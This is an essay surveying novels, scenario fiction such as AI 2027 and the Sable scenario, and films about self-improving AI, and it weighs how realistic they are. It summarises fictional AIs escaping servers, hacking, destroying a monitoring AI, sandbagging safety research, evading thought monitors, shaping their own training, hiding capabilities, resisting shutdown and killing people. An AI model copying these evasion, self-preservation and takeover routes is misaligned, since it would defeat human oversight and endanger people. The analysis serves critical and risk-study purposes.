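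The whole plot depends on the item he labels "Made Up", the use of a recommendation engine to make language more persuasive. He quotes an analysis of the problem by Jacob Perkins, chief technology officer of a company called Weotta. ELOPe has to work out what an email is about, learn which wordings led to good outcomes, and write new text. Existing software libraries could help with the first and last tasks. Learning from outcomes was much harder, because people would have to check enormous numbers of examples to teach the program what a successful exchange looks like.

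Perkins also saw that ELOPe would need more than one model of persuasive language, because people have different preferences and the same person may respond differently on different topics. If people fall into an average of M groups on each of N topics, ELOPe needs N × M language models, so a thousand topics with fifty groups each would require 50,000. Perkins noted that this gives ELOPe a natural reason to need so much computing power, which sets off the crisis in the novel.

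Now that AI agents can read and send email, the program's persuasive writing is one of the easier parts of the story to believe. Hertling's account of how it goes from wording emails to making plans is harder to accept. A program could learn from old emails which phrases get a purchase approved, but not that it should buy weapons for a barge. A computer scientist on Goodreads who programs AI for games made a similar objection. The book scared him a bit, but he thought it made a few too many leaps from recognising patterns to understanding cause and effect.

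Other readers found the people less believable than the program. One complained that the plot works only if company bosses and world leaders never meet or phone each other. Another doubted that major Western governments would all move their email to Avogadro within a couple of weeks, and a third doubted that ELOPe could buy oil tankers and turn them into data centres within days. A reader with long experience of the technology industry believed everything except the speed of procurement, but added that ELOPe might have sped it up. Another wondered why none of Avogadro's brilliant staff tries to talk to ELOPe.

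Google employees raised a related objection, telling Hertling that they worked in the same place and settled far more in person. ELOPe's takeover depends on a company like Hertling's old one, where people rarely saw each other. In his example of the manager on holiday, one phone call to the manager would expose the trick.

### Hertling's sequels

Hertling uses a different kind of accident in *A.I. Apocalypse*, set in 2025. Leon Tsarev is an American high-school student whose uncle in Russia runs a botnet, a collection of hijacked computers, for the mafia. ELOPe's activities have weakened the botnet, and a gangster threatens Leon until he agrees to write a virus to restore it. Leon, who hopes to study biology, designs the virus, Phage, to evolve and to take useful code from the machines it infects, much as bacteria pick up genes from one another. His uncle releases it on 5,000 computers.

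By the time Leon wakes up the next day, telephones, vehicles and electronic door locks have stopped working, and New York is starting to burn because the fire engines cannot move. Copies of Phage begin to work together like the cells of a body. They become intelligent and trade with each other, then with people. The most aggressive of them declare war on ELOPe and humanity, and a worldwide battle takes place within minutes. A master password built into Avogadro's network routers can be used to shut down the internet, and the public later calls the aftermath the Year of No Internet.

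Phage is a self-spreading program rather than a product. It evolves into a civilisation of AIs, which Hertling calls the biggest leap in the book. He thinks something like this will inevitably happen, because he sees it as life evolving in a different material, but he admits it probably could not happen so quickly.

The last two novels are less relevant to accidents with ordinary software, because people in them already live with superhuman AIs. In *The Last Firewall* (2013), an institute controls AIs through licences and social reputation, until an AI called Adam evades these controls by isolating itself from the global network. Humanity narrowly survives. In *The Turing Exception* (2015), the United States has responded by banning powerful AI. A secret group of AIs keeps calculating whether it is more likely to survive by attacking people or by leaving them alone, and eventually concludes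 that attacking is the better option.

### A trading system, a spam filter and a game

Robert Harris published *The Fear Index* in 2011, the same year as *Avogadro Corp*. Its main character, Alexander Hoffmann, is a former CERN physicist who runs a hedge fund in Geneva. His trading system, VIXAL-4, searches the news and the internet for signs of fear and bets on how frightened investors will behave. Hoffmann receives a rare book by Charles Darwin that covers the expression of fear, an intruder attacks him at home, and someone anonymously buys every work in his wife's art exhibition. VIXAL has been sending messages and spending money in Hoffmann's name, so the records suggest that he arranged all of this himself.

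VIXAL is designed to profit from fear, and Harris implies that it has learned to create it. It also drops most of its hedges, the opposing bets meant to protect the fund from a heavy loss. The chief risk officer objects, but the fund is making too much money for anyone to listen. He loses his job and dies in the building's lift shaft. Hoffmann sets fire to a building that houses VIXAL's servers and is badly burned, but the system survives and his business partner lets it go on trading.

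The climax takes place during the real "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. American regulators traced the start of the crash to a large automated sell order in an already volatile market. In Harris's version, VIXAL plays a part in the crash and makes an enormous profit.

VIXAL is a better test of instrumental goals than ELOPe because its instruction to make money does not mention its survival, yet it acquires its own servers and survives an attempt to destroy it. It is a less clear example of an intelligence explosion, since Harris shows little of how it improves. Hoffmann also wanted an intelligent system, having worked on machines that learn for themselves before he went into finance, but he did not want one that made plans involving him.

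In Charles Stross's *Rule 34* (2011), the product is a spam filter. Detective Inspector Liz Kavanaugh works for a police unit in near-future Edinburgh that watches the internet for bizarre crazes people might copy. She investigates the death of a former spammer in what looks like a grotesque domestic accident. Others in the spam business, she learns, are dying in similar ways elsewhere in Europe. The cause is ATHENA, a system researchers developed to fight spam. It has moved from blocking messages to killing the people responsible for them, by interfering with the ordinary devices and supplies around them. Each death looks like an isolated accident to the local police, so the pattern appears only when investigators compare cases across borders.

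Sawyer's Webmind also rids the world of spam, and because it is a person with a conscience, its grateful users have no reason to fear it. A researcher in *Rule 34* explains that his field has little interest in giving machines a humanlike self, because people want software that solves their problems and has no ambitions of its own. Stross's ATHENA becomes a murderer without any such ambitions. Its task is to stop spam, and killing spammers accomplishes that. It is still operating at the end of the book.

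*Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), by a writer who uses the name Iceman, is fan fiction based on the children's television series *My Little Pony*. The toy company Hasbro wants an online game, and a studio led by a programmer named Hanna builds an AI to run it. The AI plays Princess Celestia, the ponies' ruler, and readers usually call it CelestAI. The story only partly fits the pattern of accidental superintelligence. Hasbro wants only a successful game, but Hanna intends the AI to be intelligent and to improve itself, because she fears that someone else will soon build a more dangerous one. She gives it the goal of satisfying human values "through friendship and ponies".

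CelestAI does what Hanna asked. It gives each player perfectly suited companions and adventures, earns money from the game and designs better hardware. It then develops a way to copy a human mind into the game, which destroys the original brain. Hanna has forbidden it to do this without the person's consent, but not to persuade people to agree. CelestAI knows each player intimately and can wait for years, until a person is ill or lonely, or until most of the neighbours have gone. The consent rule therefore gives people about as little protection as the approval process at Avogadro, because the software in both stories is persuasive enough to overcome people's resistance.

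Almost everyone eventually moves into the game, and most of them are happy there. CelestAI converts the Earth into computing material to satisfy them better, and then spreads to other stars. When it detects radio signals from an alien civilisation, it finds that the aliens do not fit its definition of "human", so it uses their planet for material as well.

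## How do stories by people close to AI research describe it?

Hertling listed the real and invented technologies in *Avogadro Corp* on his blog, separately from the novel. Scenario fiction includes this kind of information in the story itself. It consists of dated, detailed stories about how the future of AI might go, which their writers offer as forecasts or warnings. Many of these writers are AI researchers, forecasters or people who study the risks of AI.

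The best-known example is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland is a top-ranked forecaster. Most chapters cover a single month and give the number of AI copies running, how fast they think and how much computing power the company has. Footnotes and boxes explain where the numbers come from and how unsure the writers are about them. The characters are thin by comparison. Staff at the company, OpenBrain, have no names, and nobody has a life outside work.

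Scenario writers also claim more for their stories than novelists do, although some claim much more than others. *AI 2027* states its goal as "predictive accuracy". Gwern Branwen, an essayist who follows AI research closely, presented an earlier story mainly as a way to stretch readers' imaginations. Of the stories in this group, his is the closest to an unplanned intelligence explosion.

### An experiment left running overnight

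Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) takes its title from Clippy, the cartoon paperclip that interrupted Microsoft Office users with offers of help. The paperclip also refers to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI turns everything into paperclips because its makers told it to produce them.

A researcher at MoogleBook, a fictional technology giant, has written a paper about HQU, a program that evolves neural networks by trial and error. A reviewer wants error bars, so the researcher has to repeat the experiment. He starts the run and goes out drinking in San Francisco, expecting to collect the results the next afternoon. The run is just small enough to avoid an international agreement that would require a month's notice and an ethics board's approval. The agreement is meant to prevent another accident like the one with FluttershAI, whose name alludes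 to the ponies of *Friendship Is Optimal*.

HQU tries out many networks on games, programming problems and websites, and gives more computing power to those that earn the most reward. Within an hour, one of them has made a slightly better choice than usual, and the improvements start to compound. Branwen doesn't specify the choice, which might be a clever design people gave up on thirty years ago or a faulty processor that gave the network too many resources. At three in the morning, the network suddenly solves a whole class of problems in a new way and forms a concept of itself as something that acts in the world. The researcher is asleep, and his graphs show only a small bump.

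HQU is also learning to predict text from the internet, including an old dialogue about an evil AI called Clippy that behaves well until it can seize power. To predict the dialogue, HQU must work out what Clippy would do, and it notices that Clippy's situation matches its own. HQU estimates a 0.001 per cent chance that it is Clippy. But Clippy could take over the computers that calculate its reward and set the reward as high as it liked, and a reward that large makes even a tiny chance worth acting on. HQU begins to favour things Clippy would do, such as learning to hack. It then treats its own behaviour as evidence that it is Clippy, and the probability rises to 0.1 per cent and keeps climbing.

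MoogleBook has given HQU live internet access because practising only on old copies of websites would make it less useful. HQU finds a badly written web form, breaks into the server behind it and copies itself there. The copy, which now thinks of itself as Clippy, cannot tell whether anyone has noticed. Hiding for years would be its best plan if nobody has, but fatal if people are already hunting for it. Nobody is looking for it, but it decides to move fast, which Branwen calls an understandable mistake.

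Over the next week, Clippy does the following:

1. It exploits a flaw in a cryptocurrency and spends the money on cloud computing, appearing on video calls with a fake face when a salesperson needs convincing.
2. It discovers a bug in the Linux operating system that lets it take over a billion devices.
3. It starts quarrels online to distract or discredit the researchers who could identify it.
4. It destroys LevAIthan, a government AI that has worked out what is happening.
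5. It trains a much larger successor, Clippy2, which matches the best human minds at almost everything.

LevAIthan comes closest to stopping Clippy. Its designers built it from many small models that communicate in ways people can read, which makes it safe but slow. It tells its overseers to push the big red button. They have no authority to do that, so they run the analysis again to rule out a false alarm. Clippy uses hijacked drones to trigger the explosive charges that cut LevAIthan's power and connections. By the time people shut down large parts of the internet, Clippy2 is almost ready. Its nanomachines then wipe out humanity, and within a month it is launching the remaining nuclear missiles as it turns its attention to space.

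The researcher reappears in bracketed passages throughout the week. He oversleeps, loses money on the cryptocurrency and argues with strangers on Twitter. Branwen never shows him connecting any of this with his experiment.

### What Branwen took from research

Branwen set out to describe a fast takeoff using only effects that researchers already knew about in 2022, and published an annotated bibliography with the story. HQU descends from AutoML-Zero, a Google project that evolved simple learning programs from basic mathematical operations. The change at three in the morning is an example of "grokking", in which a network that has memorised its examples suddenly learns the rule behind them. Researchers had first described this in small networks learning arithmetic, which is very different from a network discovering that it exists. The cryptocurrency is less convincing. It hides transactions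 with zero-knowledge proofs, and Clippy exploits a rounding error in them, but real systems of this kind use exact arithmetic and don't round.

Evolving networks from scratch did not become the usual way to build powerful AI. *AI 2027* explains that developers instead train one enormous network to predict text, and then to follow instructions and complete tasks. HQU's practice on websites and programming problems was a better guess, since companies now train AI agents in much the same way. Its interest in cheating was also a better guess. *AI 2027* cites a case in which OpenAI's researchers caught a model hacking the system that graded it, partly because the model had written "let's hack" in its reasoning. HQU also keeps learning while it works, an ability that *AI 2027* still placed in the future three years later.

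The size of the experiment is harder to accept. HQU is about a hundredth the size of LevAIthan, and researchers in the story believe that only an AI at least a hundred times larger than the biggest existing models would develop a concept of itself. Branwen relies on an unusual training set-up and some luck to explain why a small model gets there first. The plot needs this luck because a larger run would have required notice and approval, and somebody would probably have been watching it.

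### Companies that build it on purpose

In *AI 2027*, companies build powerful AI on purpose. OpenBrain wants to automate its own research and hopes to start an intelligence explosion before its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Agent-1, its first model built for this purpose, speeds up its progress in AI methods by 50 per cent in early 2026. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, which makes OpenBrain and the US government even less willing to slow down.

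In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at thirty times human speed. Progress is only about four times as fast as it would be without AI, because programming is only one part of research and experiments need computing power. Good's argument left open how quickly machines would improve, and *AI 2027* tries to answer that question by estimating these bottlenecks month by month. Progress is ten times as fast by June and fifty times by September, when OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4.

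In "AI 2027", the company OpenBrain wants its models to be honest, but it can check their honesty only on narrow questions with clear answers. On other questions, training rewards whatever looks honest. One model, Agent-4, ends up wanting to succeed at its tasks and advance AI research, and treats the company's rules as an annoyance. It does not try to escape, because the company is about to let it design its own successor.

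Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, then notices that it does better at some safety research when random noise disturbs its thinking, as if it had been using part of its ability to do the work badly. Other tests suggest that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and takeover. The safety team wants to stop using it, and somebody leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives hears both sides. The evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind, so the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

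Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 gains influence by being an excellent adviser and lobbyist. By the end of 2027, people have probably lost their last chance to keep control. Agent-5 then runs much of the economy and the armed forces. In 2029 it makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart to replace them both with a single joint AI. In mid-2030 this AI decides that people are in its way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. The group also wrote a second ending, which branches off at the committee's vote. In that ending, OpenBrain slows down and people stay in charge.

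The group wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. It also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, include a shorter scenario midway through their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to SuperSummary's study guide of the same title, a company called Galvanic has just finished training an AI named Sable and tests it overnight on difficult mathematics, including the Riemann Hypothesis, which nobody had proved when the book came out. The test runs on 200,000 specialised chips for sixteen hours. Sable thinks in long lists of numbers instead of words. According to passages quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone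 Dies*, notes to a video version of the story, a person would need at least fourteen thousand years to think as many thoughts as Sable does in that time.

Like HQU, Sable changes while the engineers are away. Galvanic has trained it not to think about escaping, but after an hour its way of thinking has changed so much that the safeguards no longer detect the forbidden thoughts. Sable has no internet access, so it takes advantage of its own training. It knows that in the morning the engineers will adjust the model to reinforce whatever thinking led to correct answers, so while solving some of the problems it repeats the thoughts it wants future copies to have. It could prove the Riemann Hypothesis but doesn't, to avoid attracting attention. The engineers are pleased with the results, reinforce the thoughts and release Sable to business customers a few days later.

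Copies of Sable at different companies begin to cooperate. They steal the file that contains the model, rent or hijack 2,000 chips, and earn money through fraud and freelance work. Sable also sabotages rival AI projects. It then tricks a researcher into creating a virus that causes cancer. Sable makes itself indispensable by designing the treatments, and robots replace the workers who die.

Sable is not yet superintelligent when it does this. It avoids retraining itself because that might change its goals, so it faces the same problem with its successors as Galvanic does with Sable. The intelligence explosion begins only three years after Sable leaves the laboratory, when it understands its own workings well enough to rewrite itself safely. The remaining people die as a side effect of its industry, unless it has already killed them on purpose.

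| | Clippy | Agent-4 and its successors | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the growth | A routine experiment that nobody is watching | A company's plan to automate AI research | An overnight test, then a commercial release |
| How long it takes | About a week from escape to matching the best human minds | Nine months from the first superhuman programmer to superintelligence | Three years from the laboratory to superintelligence |
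| What the AI wants | The highest possible reward | To do research, to grow and to avoid being shut down | Knowledge, efficiency and other things nobody chose |
| When people could have stopped it | During the run, if anybody had checked it | At the committee's vote, or by the end of 2027 | In the few days before its release |

Like ELOPe, all three AIs pursue computers and influence as instrumental goals. The stories differ more in the human failures that let the AIs succeed. MoogleBook's researcher isn't paying attention, and Galvanic's engineers look at results that Sable has arranged for them. OpenBrain's committee sees the warning but decides that the race with China matters more, so better monitoring alone would not have saved OpenBrain.

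*If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an earlier warning would help only if people used the extra time to change course. For instance, governments could make laboratories check that they are not producing dangerous DNA.

### Scenarios without a takeover

Two widely read scenarios from 2026 use a similar form but have no rogue machine. One is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* by Citrini Research and Alap Shah, which Lichtenberg (2026) called "a highly speculative piece of financial fiction" in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. It is written as an investment memo from June 2028. AI agents do exactly what their customers want, but they have replaced so many office workers that American unemployment is 10.2 per cent and share prices are 38 per cent below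 their October 2026 peak, according to extracts in a forum post also titled *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Companies produce more than ever, but people who have lost well-paid jobs can't afford to buy as much as before.

*Europe 2031*, by Juijn, Petropoulos and colleagues (2026), is a novella-like story about two fictional characters, and it credits *AI 2027* with introducing the format. It starts with real events, including the arrival of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model so skilled at hacking that the company withheld it from the public. That makes Clippy's discovery of a bug in Linux seem less far-fetched. In the invented part, Europe falls behind while the United States and China race each other. In the plot summary, criminals use a freely available model for a wave of ransomware attacks in 2027, and Washington rations access to the best AI in 2029. By 2031 the White House is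 demanding control of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, and Europe must accept American protection, side with China or become isolated.

In both stories, people lose their jobs or political independence to other people who have better AI. Both stories make the future alarming without an accidental superintelligence.

### Does the detail help?

In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Lifland said that vague statements about the future are more likely to be true. But he said that working through the details produces specific claims people can examine, even if each claim is unlikely.

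The detail in these stories can reveal assumptions that a general argument would hide. According to a box in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's models stop reasoning in English from March 2027 and use numbers that people cannot read. The box adds that if AIs still reason in mostly honest English when they take over research, people would notice bad intentions much more easily and the story would be considerably more hopeful. Readers learn from this which technical development to watch, which they would not learn from a general warning that advanced AI might deceive its makers.

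Citrini's memo had a similar effect on readers of the forum LessWrong. One asked why the US central bank could not simply create money and hand it out. Another replied that it could, but that the memo was about the small chance that the bank would do too little, too late. By following the plot step by step, the readers found that the crash therefore depends on a government failure as well as on AI.

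The same detail can also mislead. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once all the earlier ones have happened. Every step looks like a good bet, but the chance that all ten happen is

0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 (ten times) = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11,

or about 11 per cent. With 90 per cent at each step, it would still be only 35 per cent. For the whole story to be as likely as not, each step would need a chance of about 93 per cent.

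People tend not to do this multiplication when they read a story. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described asking professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations completely. Forecasters asked about a break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland gave a higher probability than those asked only about a break. These estimates can't both be right, because a break could also happen without an invasion. Adding the invasion made the event easier to imagine but less likely.

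Dates cause a similar problem. The *AI 2027* group thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to match people across the board, but a footnote put their median dates, by which they thought it as likely as not to have happened, between 2028 and 2035. They moved this information to the foreword in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings, after readers had been seeing "2027" in the title for seven months.

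Some of the details are also there because they suit a story. Yudkowsky and Soares explain on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It* that they chose their set-up because it is "plausible and easy to write". They made Galvanic fairly careful so that Sable would face a challenge, and picked an especially slow and comprehensible version of Sable's expansion. These are sensible choices for writers, but they don't make the events more probable. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* objects to the whole genre and complains that people in AI keep letting fiction "seep into their brains".

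Defenders can reply that the 11 per cent applies to one exact chain of events, and that other chains may end in the same place. AI in Context's video supports this point. It gives Sable a mind more like those of current models, which reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, and AI in Context argues that the danger does not depend on major breakthroughs. Five routes with an 11 per cent chance each would give about a 44 per cent chance that at least one happens, but only if the routes were independent. Nearly all of them require both an AI with goals its makers did not intend and people who fail to stop it in time, so if either condition is missing, none of those routes can happen.

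Yudkowsky and Soares go further and, according to SuperSummary, present only the ending as a prediction. They compare this to predicting the result of a chess game against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any person. Anybody can foresee that Stockfish will win, even though nobody can foresee its moves. Objections to the virus or the stolen chips therefore don't refute their prediction, but the comparison assumes that the AI is already much stronger than people and is working against them. Sable's story cannot establish either assumption, because Yudkowsky and Soares wrote both into it.

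## What do films and television series change?

Gwern Branwen told readers in one sentence that HQU had copied itself to another server. A screenwriter would have almost nothing to show, because the server looks the same afterwards. The program also works too fast for an audience to follow, and it has no reason to explain itself aloud. Film-makers therefore show its effects on other things or turn it into a character, and both choices change the story.

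### Making software visible

The simplest visible effect is every device acting at once. All the world's telephones ring in Clarke's "Dial 'F' for Frankenstein", and they also ring at the end of *The Lawnmower Man* (1992). In the film, a scientist uses drugs and virtual reality to increase the intelligence of a gardener, Jobe, who then moves into a computer network. The audience learns from the ringing that he has escaped, without anyone having to explain how.

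*The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021) treats the idea as comedy. PAL, the voice assistant on a technology company's phones, takes revenge when the company's chief executive replaces it with household robots, ordering the robots to capture every human on Earth. When the Mitchell family hides in a shopping mall, PAL switches on everything in the shops that contains one of the company's chips, including kitchen appliances and a display of Furby toys. ABC News' *AI might be watching you* (2026), an Associated Press guide to films about AI, quotes the chief executive's belated admission that it may have been a mistake to steal people's data and give it to a hyper-intelligent AI. The robots short-circuit because they cannot decide whether the family's pug is a dog, a pig or a loaf of bread, and PAL's phone ends up in a glass of water.

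Other films show infrastructure failing. In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), an AI called the Entity takes over one country's nuclear weapons after another while American officials watch from a bunker. The Entity began as a digital weapon, so it is closer to Colossus and Skynet than to ELOPe. In the previous film, *Dead Reckoning* (2023), it tricks the crew of a Russian submarine into firing at a vessel that does not exist, and their torpedo turns back and sinks them. Intelligence staff respond by typing out their records on paper, the same defence that Gene Keyes uses in *Avogadro Corp*.

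The film also gives the Entity a human agent, an assassin named Gabriel who carries out its plans, so that the hero, Ethan Hunt, has someone to fight on the roof of a moving train. The Entity can imitate voices too, and in Venice it sends Hunt the wrong way by pretending to be his colleague Benji.

On screen, a voice or a face turns the program into a character. In *Electric Dreams* (1984), an architect called Miles overloads his home computer with data from his employer's larger machine, then pours champagne over it when it overheats. The computer becomes conscious, calls itself Edgar, plays music with the cellist upstairs and falls in love with her. Jealous of Miles, it interferes with his credit cards and his flat, but it later destroys itself so that he and the cellist can be together. The champagne explains the computer's consciousness no better than Leinster's manufacturing fluke did,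 but it gives the audience something to watch when the change happens.

*Her* (2013) presents its AI only as a voice. Theodore, a professional letter writer, buys an operating system that names itself Samantha, and he falls in love with it. The makers advertise the system as conscious, so they meant to create a mind, but nobody planned what follows. Theodore learns that Samantha is talking to 8,316 people at once and is in love with 641 of them, and he realizes how far the operating systems have outgrown their users. Soon afterwards, all the operating systems leave humanity without harming anyone.

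The British series *Doctor Who* had already combined several of these solutions in the 1966 story *The War Machines*. WOTAN, a computer in London's Post Office Tower, is about to join a worldwide network. It decides that it should run the world, hypnotises people over the telephone and makes them build armed robots. Clarke's telephone network had needed no robots a year earlier, but here they give the Doctor a weapon. He captures one and sends it back to destroy WOTAN.

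### Skynet moves into the home

James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) never shows Skynet. Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, describes it in a few lines. He says the American military connected its new defence computers to everything and trusted them to run it all, until they "got smart" and decided in a microsecond to exterminate humanity. The audience sees the robot that Skynet has sent back to 1984 to kill Sarah Connor, the mother of the future resistance leader. Arnold Schwarzenegger plays the robot, which Sarah eventually crushes in a hydraulic press.

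*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) adds a timeline for the takeoff. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, learns rapidly, and becomes self-aware twenty-five days later, at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, Skynet launches missiles at Russia, knowing that Russia's reply will destroy the people trying to stop it. Its makers have already given it the weapons, as Colossus's makers did.

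Jonathan Mostow's *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003) comes much closer to a story about a self-spreading program. A strange computer virus is invading servers around the world. Skynet might be able to remove the virus, but Robert Brewster, the Air Force general in charge of developing Skynet, does not want to give it control of the military's systems. He gives in under pressure from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The virus was Skynet all along, so the officials' attempt to remove it has given it control of their weapons.

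Sarah's son John and Brewster's daughter Kate travel to a mountain bunker to blow up Skynet's core. They find an old fallout shelter with equipment too primitive to help against Skynet. There is no core, because Skynet has become software running on connected computers worldwide. Brewster sent them there only so that they would survive. They listen to frightened voices on the radio as the missiles fly. According to the *Terminator 3* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the ending amounts to advice to "find your significant other and hide".

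This version of Skynet is harder to stop, but its decision to start a nuclear war makes less sense. It depends on ordinary computers in offices and homes and on the cities' electricity and communications, and a nuclear war would destroy much of all three. The original Skynet, in a protected military installation, is more likely to survive one.

In *Terminator Genisys* (2015), Skynet has become Genisys, an operating system that will connect people's phones, tablets and other devices. The public is looking forward to it, and clocks around San Francisco count down to its launch. An article on Thought Leader, a South African commentary site, highlights a scene in which a man boasts of being "completely connected" through everything he owns. The film's producer, David Ellison, explained the change in an interview with Den of Geek. He described Cameron's films as Cold War allegories about the fear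 of a new holocaust. He argued that people now buy phones with microphones and fingerprint scanners and cannot live without them, so Skynet no longer has to break down the door because "you invited it in".

The launch is even less of an accident than it appears. Skynet has turned John Connor into a machine and sent him back in time to help the company develop Genisys, so the operating system is a disguise for a mind that already exists. The film also gives Skynet visible forms again, including a hologram of a boy who grows into a man as the launch approaches and a headquarters that the heroes blow up. A scene during the credits shows that its core has survived underground. Mostow's film had ended with the discovery that Skynet had no core. This film, made twelve years later, restores one, although a program designed to run on everybody's phone should need it even less.

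### A network, a restaurant app and a game

The last episode of the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley* (2019) features an AI with no robot body or voice. Richard Hendricks's company, Pied Piper, is about to launch PiperNet, a replacement internet that runs on its users' own devices and protects their privacy. In the previous episode, the network struggles at a festival. According to The A.V. Club, a competitor tells Richard that nobody has sabotaged it and that his algorithm cannot cope with so many users. Richard rescues the network by adding an AI that his colleague Gilfoyle has built, which keeps improving the network by itself. Earlier in the season, the same AI deleted a program when asked to remove its bugs.

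Pied Piper then wins a huge contract with the telephone company AT&T. Monica, another colleague, gives Richard a framed screenshot of their text messages, and he notices a small oddity in it and becomes suspicious. He discovers that the network has developed a way to bypass encryption, the scrambling that keeps messages, bank accounts and weapons systems secure.

This is technically plausible. A compression program makes files smaller by finding patterns and describing them more briefly, but well-encrypted data looks like random noise, with no patterns to use. A program optimised to make all traffic smaller would therefore do better if it could remove the encryption first. Nobody at Pied Piper asked for that, and it defeats the purpose of a network they built for privacy. This makes PiperNet a runaway optimiser in the same sense as ELOPe.

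According to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *‘Silicon Valley’ cracks its last jokes*, the team cannot quietly cancel the launch because somebody else might work out what they had done and repeat it. They decide to make the technology fail so publicly that nobody will want to try. Gilfoyle sabotages the software, and Dinesh, who knows the money will tempt him, has security keep him out of the event. Eggplante reports that an unsuspecting employee then undoes the sabotage, and Dinesh cannot get past security to fix it. Phones running the app eventually give off an ultrasonic noise that attracts rats from all over the city, and the company collapses in disgrace. In a documentary set ten years later, Richard looks for the drive where he kept the dangerous code and cannot find it.

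*Silicon Valley* comes closest of the screen stories to an unplanned intelligence explosion. The software has an everyday purpose, nobody wanted the result, and the change happens within weeks. But PiperNet lacks a general mind and becomes superhuman only at the tasks involved in moving data. *'Silicon Valley' Is Over* (Rowles, 2019) says the launch would have "destroyed the human race", but a world without working encryption would be dangerous even if the network never developed any other goals.

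The characters also give up their lead, which OpenBrain's committee in *AI 2027* refuses to do. Book and Film Globe's *Uncanny Valley* objects that this is too easy on Richard. He saves the world in one humiliating evening, while most real companies would have to repair a dangerous product while staying in business.

*Mrs. Davis* (2023), a comedy drama by Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof, begins long after the takeover. Most of the world consults an AI through an earpiece and adores it. Americans call it Mrs. Davis, and people in other countries use other names. Simone, a nun who hates the AI, agrees to look for the Holy Grail because the AI promises to switch itself off if she succeeds. The series never gives the AI a voice of its own and makes it visible through the people who speak for it. When it wants to talk to Simone, who refuses to wear an earpiece, a stranger repeats its words to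 her.

Near the end, Simone meets Joy, the programmer who wrote the software as an app for the restaurant chain Buffalo Wild Wings. The company turned it down, so she released it to the public. Several of the AI's apparent mysteries come from the app's original purpose. Its most devoted users earn "wings", and it wants the Grail because the code describes complete customer satisfaction as the company's holy grail. Simone finishes the quest and the AI keeps its promise.

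The joke about the Grail also shows precisely how a program can pursue the wrong goal. Joy's app treats a figure of speech as an instruction and sends people across the world to carry it out, without malice or any awareness that this is odd. Hernandez and Lindelof don't explain how an app that a restaurant rejected became able to guide billions of people. Mrs. Davis is also easier to stop than ELOPe. Staying switched on ought to be an instrumental goal for it too, so the ending depends on the app being unusually honourable.

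In "Plaything" (2025), an episode of Charlie Brooker's series *Black Mirror*, a lonely games reviewer named Cameron Walker visits the programmer Colin Ritman in 1994. Ritman shows him Thronglets, a computer game without goals or enemies in which the player looks after small yellow creatures that multiply. Ritman regards the creatures as living things, although his employer expects a product to sell. Walker steals a copy and, after taking LSD, comes to understand the creatures' chirping. When an acquaintance tortures and kills some of them for fun, Walker kills him.

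Over the next forty years, Walker buys the creatures more and better hardware, and they become a single intelligence that he calls the Throng. In 2034 he lets the police arrest him. During questioning he asks for a pen and paper, draws a symbol, and holds it up to the security camera. The symbol contains instructions that let the Throng into the government's central computer. Every phone and loudspeaker emits a piercing signal, and everyone in the police station collapses. Walker believes people will wake up joined with the Throng and free of the urge to fight. The episode ends as he holds out a hand to one of the detectives on the floor.

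Brooker uses the old solution of having every device act at once, but he gives the software a believable way to grow. The Throng depends on Walker to buy its processors, much as ELOPe depends on Avogadro's staff. The police station makes the story less realistic, because it requires a government to connect an interview-room camera to the computer that runs the country. As in *Terminator 3*, nobody stops the machine, and viewers have to decide whether the result is a catastrophe.

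Film-makers have kept returning to the subject in 2026. In *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, released in American cinemas in February, a man who says he is from the future recruits customers in a Los Angeles diner to prevent a disaster caused by AI. *Mercy*, released in January, is about an AI judge in a murder trial, whose power comes from the state that appointed it. Older films have also found a new audience. In *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever*, a discussion for the American broadcaster NPR, Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026) describe cinema's long history of killer AI as now feeling "more real than ever".

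### Good-story bias

In his 2002 philosophy paper *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom suggested how stories like these might distort people's expectations. If people judge which futures are realistic partly by what they have seen in films and on television and read in novels, then futures that make good stories will seem familiar, and people will overestimate how likely they are. Bostrom called this good-story bias. He asked readers when they had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without anything to replace it. He thought this might be much more probable than a future in which heroes drive off an invasion of robot warriors, although it would make a less entertaining film.

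Bostrom introduced good-story bias with the word "suppose" and called research on risk perception messy, so the idea began as an argument rather than an experimental result. It still helps identify what film-makers have added to the basic premise of self-improving software, which is usually malice, a single culprit and a fight that people can win.

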